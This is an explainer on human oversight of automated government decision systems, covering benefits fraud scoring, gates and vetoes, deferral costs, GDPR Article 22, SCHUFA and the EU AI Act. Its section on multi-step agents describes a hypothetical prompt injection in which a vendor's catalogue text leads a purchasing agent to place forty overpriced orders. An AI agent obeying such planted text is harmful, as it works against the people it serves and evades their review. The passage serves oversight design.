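# How people watch, override, train and tune automated decision systems in government

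## What a human-in-the-loop decision system is

A human-in-the-loop decision system is an automated process for making decisions in which a person can approve, stop or override a decision, or retune the software. Public bodies use such systems to check benefit claims, look for fraud and decide which job-seekers get extra support. *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) describes a design that builds human oversight, intervention and collaboration into automated decision-making "at strategic points". The software need not involve machine learning, as *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, also counts programs that apply fixed, pre-written rules.

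Writers disagree about how much the term "human in the loop" covers. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define it narrowly, as an individual involved in one particular algorithmic decision, because that is the person lawmakers tend to think of. They also call this definition misleading, because it leaves out the people who design the system, pick its training data, choose the question it answers and evaluate its results. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that in many systems with this label the person is in control and the software merely assists. A broad definition is more useful for government, because a choice about training data can affect far more claimants than any single caseworker does.

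### From application to decision

In an invented example, a woman applies to a benefits office for help with her rent. She enters her income, household and address on a form, and the office adds her tax authority records. A model (here, a formula that a computer has fitted to past cases) turns these inputs, or variables, into a score between 0 and 100. A higher score means a greater risk that the application contains a serious error. The score only ranks applications, so a 74 does not mean a 74% chance of error.

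A variable weight is how much, and in which direction, one input changes the score. For example, a gap between declared income and the tax record might raise the score a lot, and five years at the same address might lower it slightly. To set these weights, the office assembles past applications, each with a label, which is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict (in this case "serious error" or "no serious error"). A training program then adjusts the variable weights to fit the scores to the labels as closely as it can. Developers can also give a past case a record weight, which is how much that case counts in training. For instance, they might count last year's applications double because the benefit rules have changed. Record weights are used only during training, whereas variable weights are used to score every new application.

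A score has no effect until the office sets a threshold, the cut-off above which it treats a case differently. If the threshold is 70, the system flags our applicant, who scored 74. A person can change what happens next at stages called intervention points. An intervention point can be a gate, where nothing takes effect until a person acts, or a veto, where the decision takes effect unless a person stops or changes it. This person is an official, a public employee who reviews or supervises the system's output. In a benefits office the official is usually a caseworker, and elsewhere it may be a child-protection screener or a judge.

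Suppose the official finds that the tax record refers to a job the applicant has since left. Paying her despite the flag is an override, a decision that departs from the system's output in a particular case. If the official instead refuses her despite a letter from the former employer in the file, the reason may be automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence points against it. Either decision takes effect, and she receives the money or a letter of refusal.

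Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a real process much like this one. New claimants of Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's December 2025 description of the tool, a model uses claim data to estimate in real time the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. DWP does not show the employee a risk rating or disclose that the model generated the referral. It also mixes in cases from a control group to guard against reviewer bias.

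DWP says this process involves no automated decision-making by the model, because a person always decides. That is true of the requests the model refers. But DWP also compares their payment times with those of requests "approved automatically", so at least some requests that the model does not refer are approved without an official looking at them.

Similar tools are spreading in the United States. States face financial penalties if they make too many payment errors in SNAP, the federal food-benefit programme. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that they are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems that scan applications before benefits go out.

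### Wrongful flags and missed cases

The invented office receives 10,000 applications a month, of which 600 contain a serious error. Its model flags 1,000 applications, and 400 of them do contain a serious error. The other 600 flagged applications have no serious error, so they are wrongful flags, or false positives. The model passes the remaining 200 faulty applications, which are called missed cases, or false negatives.

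| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 600 (wrongful flags) | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 (missed cases) | 8,800 | 9,000 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

Whether this is a good model depends on which ratio is used to judge it. It catches 400 of 600 errors, or 67%. Only 400 of its 1,000 flags are right, or 40%, so most flagged files have nothing seriously wrong with them. Of the 9,400 people with sound applications, 600 are flagged, or 6.4%. Overall accuracy is the least helpful figure, because the model is right about 400 + 8,800 = 9,200 applications, or 92%, while a model that never flagged anyone would be right about 9,400, or 94%, and catch no errors.

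Most of the flags are wrong because sound applications outnumber faulty ones by almost 16 to 1, so even a low error rate among the sound applications produces more flags than a high detection rate among the faulty ones. The model still does much better than chance. The 1,000 applications it flags contain 400 serious errors, nearly seven times the roughly 60 that would be found in 1,000 applications drawn at random.

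DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering the year to March 2025, reports that the model was around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control group. There were 1.4 million advances that year, worth £0.8 billion.

In a related programme, Targeted Case Reviews, the DWP is now testing a model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims to review, while staff make the decisions. Research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, cited in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, found payment errors in only 21% of reviews. That figure covers reviews in general and doesn't measure the new model's performance. If the invented office's flags were right at the same rate, 790 of its 1,000 flags would be wrong.

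The harm from a wrongful flag depends on what happens next. When DWP flags applicants and an official then approves them, the median payment arrives one day later than it otherwise would. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant is harsher because an automated check of an applicant's bank account can disqualify them with no official involved. *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026), an opinion piece in Daily Maverick, describes an unemployed applicant whose relatives have paid money into the account for an aunt's funeral. The system counts the deposits as means and rejects the application without giving the applicant a chance to explain them.

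Missed cases also do harm. They cost the government money, and a claimant whom the office overpays by mistake may have to repay the excess later.

### Where the idea came from

The loop in "human-in-the-loop" is a control loop, in which an automatic controller repeatedly compares what a machine is doing with what it should be doing and uses the difference to correct the machine. *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems* (Smith, 1967), a NASA contractor report whose tenth volume is titled "Man in the Loop", describes how the pilot's place in that loop changed. Early aircraft were unstable without a pilot's constant corrections. Once autopilots took over the stabilizing, the pilot became more of a "systems manager". Smith argued that to be in command, a pilot needs adequate information and a way to interrupt any automatic function. But a pilot can take over an interrupted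 loop only if they have been actively monitoring it, and the same is true of a caseworker.

The engineer Thomas Sheridan and others studied this managerial role under the name supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain the name by analogy with an office, where a boss gives general directions and staff turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. Their simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to override the automatic closing. In more complex systems, they found that the supervisor repeats a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the experience. The supervisor monitors and makes minor adjustments almost continuously, but applies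 lessons to planning only at long intervals.

According to Wagner and colleagues, the designers of early expert systems such as MYCIN and DENDRAL, in the 1960s and 1970s, tried to put human expertise into formal rules that could run without oversight, and they regarded human intervention as inefficient or inconsistent. Opinion shifted after prominent failures, including the discovery of racially biased results from COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. By the mid-2010s, researchers and developers increasingly favoured designs that combined software with human judgment.

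Machine learning gave the phrase a second meaning. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, applies it to workers who label training data and to anyone who marks an email as spam, which helps improve the filter. These people help train the system but don't supervise it. When the aim is to regulate a system, Rahwan instead expects the human to spot and correct misbehaviour and to be someone who can be held accountable for it. Public administration now uses the phrase in all of these senses, which partly explains why two agencies can both promise a human in the loop and mean different things.

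### Why government is a special case

A pilot and the passengers want the same thing from an autopilot. Rahwan argues that the human-in-the-loop model suits shared goals like this, but that systems with broad social effects raise a further problem because people must first agree on who gains and who loses. The invented office faces this problem every month. If it lowers its threshold, it will catch some of the 200 missed cases but also flag more people who did nothing wrong, and engineering can't settle how many wrongful flags are acceptable for each extra error caught.

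The law also often gives officials discretion, for example to judge whether a gift from a relative counts as income, and automation changes who makes that judgment. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, connect hand-coded rules with a shift from "street-level" to "system-level" bureaucracy, in which software contains the discretion that officials used to exercise case by case. They give the example of a rule that declines benefits to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule looks neutral but may discriminate against women who have taken maternity leave, because it checks only the length of the gap, while a caseworker with discretion could notice the reason for it. In a learned model, no one writes such a rule. The model derives its variable weights from past records and can reproduce the inequalities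 in them.

Rystrøm and colleagues note that administrative law in most democracies requires public bodies to explain consequential decisions to the people they affect, and that a specific public actor must be answerable for each decision. "Your score was 74" would hardly be enough of an explanation, because the applicant couldn't tell from it which fact to dispute.

Finally, applicants refused the Social Relief of Distress grant have no other office to try, whereas someone refused a bank loan can go to another bank. Daily Maverick points out that the grant is for people without a job or a consistent source of income, for whom a mistaken refusal can mean going to bed without food.

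### Acting on decisions and shaping the model

People can act on decisions while the system runs. For example, an official may read a flagged application, telephone the applicant and override the flag. People can also shape the model by choosing its data and labels, testing its output, and tuning it, which means changing its data, record weights, variables or threshold in response to the test results. EDPS considers oversight of the running system potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect.

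Reviewing flagged files cannot catch the cases the model misses, as the invented office shows. Suppose its officials read every flagged file and never make a mistake. They clear all 600 wrongful flags and confirm the 400 errors, but the 200 missed cases still go through because nobody opens those files. To reach them, the office has to retune the model or read a sample of the files it passed. Missed cases make up about 1 in 45 of the 9,000 unflagged applications, so a random sample of 450 should turn up around ten. But tuning changes how the system treats applications in general, so it will not reveal that one woman's tax record refers to a job she has left.

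At DWP, employees decide the individual referrals, while analysts compare how often the model flags each group of claimants with how often those flags prove correct. In 2024–25 the model flagged people under 35 more often than those aged 35 to 44, and its flags on the younger group were also more often correct. But for some other age groups, it flagged more people and was right less often. It also referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although officials rejected the referred requests of both groups at equivalent rates. DWP judged that there were "minimal concerns" of unfair treatment and kept the model running, but decided to retrain it.

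An employee working through referrals one at a time could hardly have seen these patterns, especially without knowing which referrals came from the model. Yet the analysts relied on these employees' decisions to test the model. They counted a flag as correct if an employee later refused the payment, so any mistakes the employees made also affected the test.

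## Where a person can intervene

People often say that a DWP employee who declines an advance and an analyst whose findings lead DWP to retrain its model are both "in the loop", but only the employee can change the outcome of the request under review. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) sort such roles by what the process would do if the person did nothing.

### Gates and vetoes

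Baum and Laux define a person as *in* the loop if and only if no run of the process can effectively produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is *on* the loop if and only if every default run of the process effectively produces a decision, but the person could intervene to prevent, modify or override that decision, or to change the process itself. A default run is one in which nobody outside the process steps in. Under both definitions, a person's role depends on this causal position, not on a job title such as "reviewer".

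A person in the loop therefore acts as a gate. Baum and Laux compare a person on the loop to a switch, which can redirect a process that runs without it. A person on the loop who can act before the decision takes effect can veto it.

The label depends on the process, so "Is there a human in the loop?" is a poor question to ask about a whole benefits system. DWP's employees are gates for the requests that its model refers to them, but nobody is a gate for the requests that the system approves automatically. Baum and Laux similarly describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver objects.

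Sheridan and Verplank's influential 1978 scale, which has ten levels running from full human control to full automation, makes this difference easy to miss. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion and then acts. Baum and Laux point out that the person's role changes in kind between these adjacent levels, from gate to veto. Suppose the only caseworker falls ill for a week just after the software has suggested 50 refusals. At level 5, no letters go out that week, whereas at level 6 all 50 go out because nobody vetoes them in time.

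Another objection, from Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), is that the scale treats more automation as less human control. But software that gathers an applicant's records automatically may give the official more time and better information for the decision. A refinement that Sheridan co-wrote in 2000 partly allows for this by separating four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Shneiderman also quotes Sheridan expressing surprise that same year at how seriously people had taken the published levels.

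When the person is slow, a gate delays action that is needed, while a veto lets a harmful action go ahead. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral, where the alarm system detected the fire but a guard had to confirm it before anyone called the fire brigade. The guard climbed to the wrong attic, and the call came more than 30 minutes after the first alert. The operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a veto. The car drove itself unless the operator took over, and its first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact.

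An office choosing between a gate and a veto should therefore ask which default does less damage if nobody acts in time. For urgent help with rent, the office may do better to pay by default and give officials a veto. A gate makes more sense before the office cuts off a payment that someone already receives.

### Live, after the fact and in advance

A person on the loop can make corrections at three different times. In live correction, which Baum and Laux call synchronous, the person watches the system and can step in before a decision takes effect. In correction after the fact (asynchronous), the person reviews logs every day or week, then adjusts the model or has it retrained. This improves later decisions but doesn't change the ones already reviewed. In correction in advance (anticipatory), the person limits what the system may do, for example by barring it from withholding more than £200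 by itself.

Every design choice limits what a system does later, so Baum and Laux set three conditions to distinguish correction in advance from ordinary design. The limit must apply to a process already in service, it must suit a particular deployment, and above all, the person must be able to inspect the results and revise it. If an office can never revise its £200 limit, the limit is just part of the system's design. Other classifications draw this line elsewhere. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, classes people as "out of the loop" if they can only decide whether to use an application and perhaps set it up. Two agencies with the same £200 rule could therefore describe it differently, one as having a human on the loop and the other as having no human involved.

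Appeals don't fit this scheme neatly. An official who overturns a refusal on appeal corrects the decision about one person after it has taken effect, whereas Baum and Laux use "after-the-fact correction" to mean correcting the system's future behaviour. The tidiest solution is to treat the appeal as a new decision process with its own gate.

### Hard cases

Suppose an official must click "approve" before each payment goes out, and does so without opening the files. Under Baum and Laux's definitions, this official is a gate, because no payment leaves without the click. They define a *human overseer* separately, as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor the process and intervene to substantially reduce the risks from AI. The official who doesn't open the files is not an overseer, while a well-prepared supervisor with a veto may qualify as one. Which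 of these arrangements satisfies the law is a separate question.

Baum and Laux go further and hold that a person acting as an overseer is always on the loop. But most people would also call it oversight when a caseworker reads a flagged file, finds that the tax record is out of date and pays the applicant, even though the caseworker is a gate. Baum and Laux would reply that the caseworker has two roles at once, and that combining them is risky because someone whose job is to keep files moving has less distance from the process. They suggest adding an independent reviewer who looks at overall patterns, or software that shows when the caseworker's judgment departs from an independent benchmark.

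Another office calculates 500 decisions overnight and holds them until a supervisor reviews the batch on Friday. Baum and Laux count this as live correction with a delay, because the supervisor can still act before any decision takes effect. They discuss the case under "people on the loop", but by their own definitions the supervisor is a gate, because the batch cannot go out until the supervisor releases it. The supervisor would have a veto only if the batch went out at five o'clock unless someone objected.

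A supervisor with a veto may also watch all day and never use it. Watching then changes none of the decisions, since each payment would have gone out anyway. Baum and Laux argue that it still has a point, because the supervisor would have stopped a faulty decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for this to be true. The supervisor must have the relevant information, notice the warning signs and interpret them correctly. They must also have a workable action available and the authority, skill and willingness to take it. Records show zero interventions both for an attentive supervisor who meets no errors and for one who is asleep, so the office could plant a few faulty decisions to see who stops them.

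### From intake to shutdown

The invented benefits office could let people step in at seven points, the first of which is intake. An official who compares the applicant's form with the letter from her former employer can correct the tax record before the model uses it. Checks at intake prevent wrongful flags and missed cases caused by wrong or absent facts, but they don't help if the model handles correct facts badly.

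The next stage is case selection, where someone decides which claims the model will score and which claims officials will read regardless of score. The office can add a random sample at this stage to look for missed cases.

After the model produces a score, an official may notice that an applicant's score of 74 is based on a job the applicant has left. The official can then correct the entry and run the model again. This catches errors in individual cases, but only if the official can see which inputs raised the score.

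Someone also sets the threshold. Raising it from 70 to 75 would clear our applicant and everyone else who scored between 70 and 74, including some whose claims contain serious errors, because a threshold separates claims only by score.

Before a decision takes effect, an official can read the flagged file and telephone the applicant. This is the best place to catch a wrongful flag when the fact needed to correct it isn't in any database. But the official may also wrongly refuse a valid claim, and never sees the files that the model did not flag.

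After a decision takes effect, the office depends on appeals and audits. Appeals mostly reveal wrongful refusals, since a claimant who has received too much has little reason to complain, so the office needs audits to find the errors that no one appeals. An applicant may lose her home before her appeal succeeds.

Finally, someone can shut the system down. Suppose the tax authority sends a corrupted file and the model flags 6,000 claims in a month instead of 1,000. At six minutes each, officials would need 600 hours to clear them. A shutdown doesn't identify individual errors, but it stops the fault from repeating. According to the law firm DLA Piper, a checklist that EDPS published in 2026 includes whether operators have the authority to override, suspend or disregard automated outputs. That authority is of little use without a fallback, because 10,000 people still need an answer. Canada's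 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to plan for continuity and to allow human intervention when appropriate.

The people at these points usually have different jobs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which changes single outputs, from systemic oversight, which recalibrates or redesigns the system or changes how staff work with it. They add compliance oversight, in which someone such as a hospital's compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties, for example by ordering retraining. A caseworker who keeps finding outdated tax records can correct each claim but cannot repair the data feed, so the office needs a way for caseworkers to report the pattern to someone who can.

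### Which cases to send to a person

Officials would need 1,000 hours a month, or roughly seven full-time staff, to read all 10,000 monthly applications at six minutes each. Reading only the flagged files would take a tenth of that time.

| Files that officials read | Hours a month | Serious errors in those files |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 1,000 flagged | 100 | 400 |
| 1,000 flagged and a random 450 others | 145 | about 410 |

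Finding the 200 missed cases would take another 900 hours, or four and a half hours per error, compared with 15 minutes per error among the flagged files.

Computer scientists call the problem of deciding when software should hand a case to a person *learning to defer*. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard comparison, between the expected loss from the software's errors and the expected loss from an expert's errors plus a fee for consulting the expert. By this standard, an office should refer a case to an official when the software's expected loss is greater than the official's expected loss and the fee combined.

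Suppose a review takes six minutes of an official's time, which costs £4, and paying a claim with a serious error loses £200. Suppose also that officials spot four in five of these errors and, for now, that they never refuse a sound claim. A flagged claim has a 40% chance of a serious error, so paying it without review costs £80 on average. If an official reviews it first, the one in five errors that officials miss cost £16 on average and the review costs £4, for a total of £20, so the office should refer the claim.

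The average unflagged claim has a 2.2% chance of a serious error. Paying it without review costs £4.44 on average in errors. Reviewing it costs £4.89, made up of £4 for the review and £0.89 for the errors the official misses, so the office should pay it without review. Both options cost £5 when the chance of error is 2.5%, and above that, review is cheaper.

This conclusion is sensitive to the assumed figures. If a faulty claim loses £250 instead of £200, paying the average unflagged claim without review costs £5.56 and reviewing it costs £5.11, so review becomes worthwhile. But if officials also wrongly refuse one sound claim in 100, and each such refusal does £300 of harm, reviewing an unflagged claim costs almost £3 more, and the office should again pay these claims without review.

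The rule requires a lot of information. A score of 74 only ranks a claim, so the office must first check a sample of claims to learn how often those with similar scores contain errors. It must also put a figure on hardship as well as on lost money, and know how accurate its officials are on each kind of case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) criticises earlier research for generally assuming that such information is available or can be collected without a tight budget. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems with limited expert capacity, where the cost of a referral depends on the state of the system. If 300 urgent claims are already waiting, one more referral delays other people, so it costs more than £4. Feedback in these systems also comes late and only from referred cases, so an office working the same way would learn little about the cases it missed.

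Handing over the whole case may be the wrong choice anyway. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a situation in which the machine has one relevant fact, the expert has another, and no rule for choosing which of the two to follow can be right more than half the time. The remedy is to ask the expert for the missing fact and give it to the model. In our example, the official would find out whether the applicant still has the job and enter the answer, and the model would score her again.

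Montreuil and colleagues suggest another use of an imperfect expert. If a forecaster always predicts temperatures that are too high, software can learn to correct the error, and the forecasts may then be worth buying. A benefits office could similarly use software to correct the estimates of officials who consistently overestimate income. But if the software makes the final decision, the official only supplies evidence.

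### Agents that take many steps

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching records, writing to claimants or placing orders. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that buys supplies for a manufacturer. A vendor's catalogue page contains text instructing the reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows this instruction and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would place one bad order.

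The monthly reviewer can correct the agent only after all forty orders have taken effect. A gate before each order would have given someone forty chances to notice the price, but an agent that needs permission for everything saves little work. Temporal, which makes software for running long automated processes, describes a compromise in a guide updated in October 2026. The agent carries out ordinary actions without asking, pauses before risky ones, and cancels them if a person refuses or fails to answer in time. This is still a gate because risky actions don't go ahead without approval. Its weak point is the test for risk, because an order for routine supplies at an inflated price might well pass as ordinary.

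Darapaneni and colleagues offer a formula for how much to review. Let *a* be the share of actions the agent takes without review, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β the extent to which errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action is then

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

If errors don't spread, β is zero and the best policy is to review every action when *h* exceeds *c* and none when it is lower. If errors do spread and *h* is below *c*, costs are lowest when the share of actions left unreviewed is (c − h) / 2βh, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if a review costs £10, the harm is £3 and β is 1.5, a person should review 22% of the agent's actions. If errors didn't spread, the best policy would be to review none. If the harm rises to £8, the share to review rises to 92%. Darapaneni and colleagues call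 this a conceptual model and say that nobody has measured its parameters in a real deployment. It therefore supports the general point about spreading errors better than it supports any particular percentage.

Agents can also pass work to other agents. If each handover preserves 97% of what the person originally wanted, five handovers lose about 14% of it and ten lose about 26%. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend that no agent receive wider authority than the agent that delegated to it.

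Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents. Baum and Laux think limits set in advance can still work where agents act too fast for anyone to follow. A rule stopping the purchasing agent after five consecutive orders from one vendor would have ended the episode at the fifth order. But someone has to think of the rule first, and this one would not stop an agent that overpaid several vendors in turn.

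### How much the person contributes

A person can be necessary to a decision and still have little influence over it. Chiodo and colleagues measure influence using the *oracle machine*, a concept from the theory of computation. It is an idealised computer that can pause, send a question to an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer. In their account, the software is the machine and the official is the oracle. A question is *real* only if different answers could lead to different outputs, and stopping the machine with no output doesn't count as an output.

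They distinguish three set-ups:

- In *trivial monitoring*, the machine asks no real questions, and the person can only let it finish or stop it. The input alone fixes the result, which makes the machine a "total function".
- In *endpoint action*, the machine asks exactly one real question and gives the answer as its output. Mathematicians call this a "many-one reduction".
- In *involved interaction*, the machine asks more than one real question, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and keeps computing between answers. This is a "Turing reduction".

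The paper's example is a route planner. A driver who can only take or ignore a single suggested route is doing only trivial monitoring, and one who picks from several routes takes an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the driver says "I want to visit my sibling" and answers questions about dates and luggage. The planner may then recommend the train instead.

This classification is separate from the distinction between gates and vetoes. An official who must release each payment, and whose only alternative is to leave it frozen, is a gate but contributes no more than a trivial monitor does. If the official can either pay or refuse, as DWP's employees can, the two choices lead to different decisions, so the gate becomes an endpoint action.

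The formal account also has limits, some of which Chiodo and colleagues point out. A fixed list of 20 yes-or-no questions is computationally equivalent to a single choice among 1,048,576 options, but no official could choose among that many. A machine might also prompt a person with a question it could easily compute the answer to, such as "What is 1+1?" The definitions count answers that could matter, so an auditor still has to check whether those answers matter in practice.

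Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where the stakes are high, because the official can bring in knowledge early and notice problems before the end. They also argue that the more the official shapes the result, the harder it unavoidably becomes to explain which contribution caused a mistake and who should answer for it. Each answer changes what the machine does next, and each question changes how the official sees the case. Responsibility is easier to trace with an endpoint action, but the official may have only an unexplained score to go on.

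The trade-off is probably less strict than they suggest. If the software asks one factual question and records the answer, an investigator can rerun the model with a different answer and compare the results. This method stops working in a long exchange, because the investigator would have to guess how the official would have answered questions that never came up. An open-ended conversation with a language model is therefore much harder to investigate than a form with three extra boxes.

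A simple set-up also doesn't ensure that blame falls in the right place. Chiodo and colleagues classify the Uber car's set-up as trivial monitoring, and its simplicity made the operator easy to identify. The operator, not Uber, bore the criminal liability, although the software had failed to recognise a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk and investigators had criticised the company's safety culture.

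## What makes a person's involvement count in law

An official may have to approve a decision, or be able to veto it, and still have no real chance of changing it, so regulators ask whether the official's involvement is *meaningful*. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a "token gesture" is not enough. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adds that the reviewer should have enough time for the review.

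### Four reviewers, each lacking one thing

In the invented benefits office, the applicant's tax record still shows a job she has left. An official who meets all four conditions reads the letter from her former employer, checks the date and pays her.

An official without authority also reads the letter and believes it, but has to refuse her because a manager blocks every override. EDPS describes a similar problem in Poland, where software sorted job-seekers into three categories of support between 2014 and 2019. Advisors could formally change a category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. A regulator judging whether officials have authority has to find out what happens to those who use it, because a job description will not show this.

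An official without competence is free to pay her but doesn't know that tax records can run months behind. They assume the record is current, decide that the letter must be false and refuse her, and they would do the same with an extra hour to read the file.

If the letter is still waiting to be scanned, even a competent official with plenty of time sees only the form, the tax record and the score. They can repeat the model's reasoning but have no other information to check it against. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), addressed this in guidance published in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use.

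Time is the easiest condition to check with arithmetic. At six minutes each, the office's 1,000 flagged files take 100 hours a month. If the office provides only 25 hours, each file gets 90 seconds, which is too little time to read a letter and telephone an employer. The officials could instead spend six minutes on each of 250 files, but they would then be refusing the other 750 applicants without any review.

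EDPS also lists "fitting intentions", a condition that is harder to inspect. Its example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared tax data with welfare recipients' reported income and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff could in theory override a notice, but their targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many staff processed them without proper review. A court can examine such targets more easily than it can establish what an official intended.

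### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person explicitly consents to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A benefits office will usually need the last exception.

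Because a person's involvement must be meaningful, having someone sign each decision does not always take it outside the rule on "solely" automated decisions. The Court further limited this way of avoiding the rule in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21).

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weightings as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case.

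The Court was mainly concerned about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, it alone would have owed the applicant an explanation of the logic behind it, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA calculated its scores. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty to explain.

Suppose officials at the invented office refuse 970 of the 1,000 applications that the model flags. Only 400 of the 1,000 contain a serious error, so at least 570 of the refusals are wrong, and the most likely explanation is that officials are following the flag. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score may then count as the decision even though an official signed every letter. But a high rate of agreement does not prove this by itself, because careful officials would also refuse 970 applications if 970 of the flags were correct. A court has to find out how the officials reached their conclusions, and the Court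 of Justice gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

Article 22 also covers approvals. When the office pays an unflagged applicant with no official involved, that decision has a legal effect, so the office probably needs a law that authorises automatic approvals. Few applicants would go to court over being paid, which may be why automatic approvals attract less attention than refusals.

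### Is being selected for a check a decision?

When a flag only puts a file in front of an official, it is unclear whether the flag is a "decision". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, reads the word broadly. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) do not rule out that showing someone particular content through a recommender system is a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, particularly where the consequences can be serious.

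The Dutch government has faced this question over software that selects tax returns and benefit applications for checking. In August 2025, in *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, AP urged the tax authority, the Belastingdienst, to draw up a plan for testing its selection tools against Article 22. AP held that people should feel significant effects only after meaningful human intervention. The Belastingdienst's response listed AP's three concerns, including that meaningful intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority could not yet show that it did.

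The last part of that concern matters to any office, because diligent officials who leave no record of their reasons look just like careless ones. The effects of the wait matter too. The typical one-day delay at DWP is minor, but if an office withheld someone's rent money for six weeks until an official opened the file, the flag would do serious harm before any person was involved.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording it as part of a wider package to simplify digital law. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the member states have agreed their negotiating position on the package, but talks with the European Parliament can't start until the Parliament has agreed its own.

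### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

Article 22 applies to decisions, whereas the EU's AI Act regulates the systems that make or support them. Article 14 requires the provider of a "high-risk" system, the organisation that develops it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to this task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
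- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Under Article 26, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider is therefore responsible for building an override button into the software, and the deployer is responsible if a manager forbids staff to press it. A benefits office that builds its own model has the duties of both provider and deployer.

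An office can't avoid them by adding a reviewer. The European Commission writes in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) that human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose puts it on the high-risk list. In one example, which closely resembles the invented office, software flags benefit applications for possible irregularities or fraud, and a case handler then investigates. The Commission classes the software as high-risk because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay or possible refusal.

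This classification doesn't depend on whether the case handler can overturn the output. But if a reviewer can't in fact overturn it, the deployer would be in breach of Article 26 because the reviewer lacks authority, and the provider might also have breached Article 14.

The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, and the person's role can affect whether a system qualifies. The Commission says a chatbot that looks up facts for case handlers, such as an applicant's age, can be exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk because its answers materially influence the decision. Software that summarises medical reports can also be exempt if the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This last exemption looks fragile, because a case handler with 90 seconds per file will read the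 summary and skip the report, whatever the instructions require. Software that profiles people cannot be exempt, and the invented office's risk score almost certainly profiles people.

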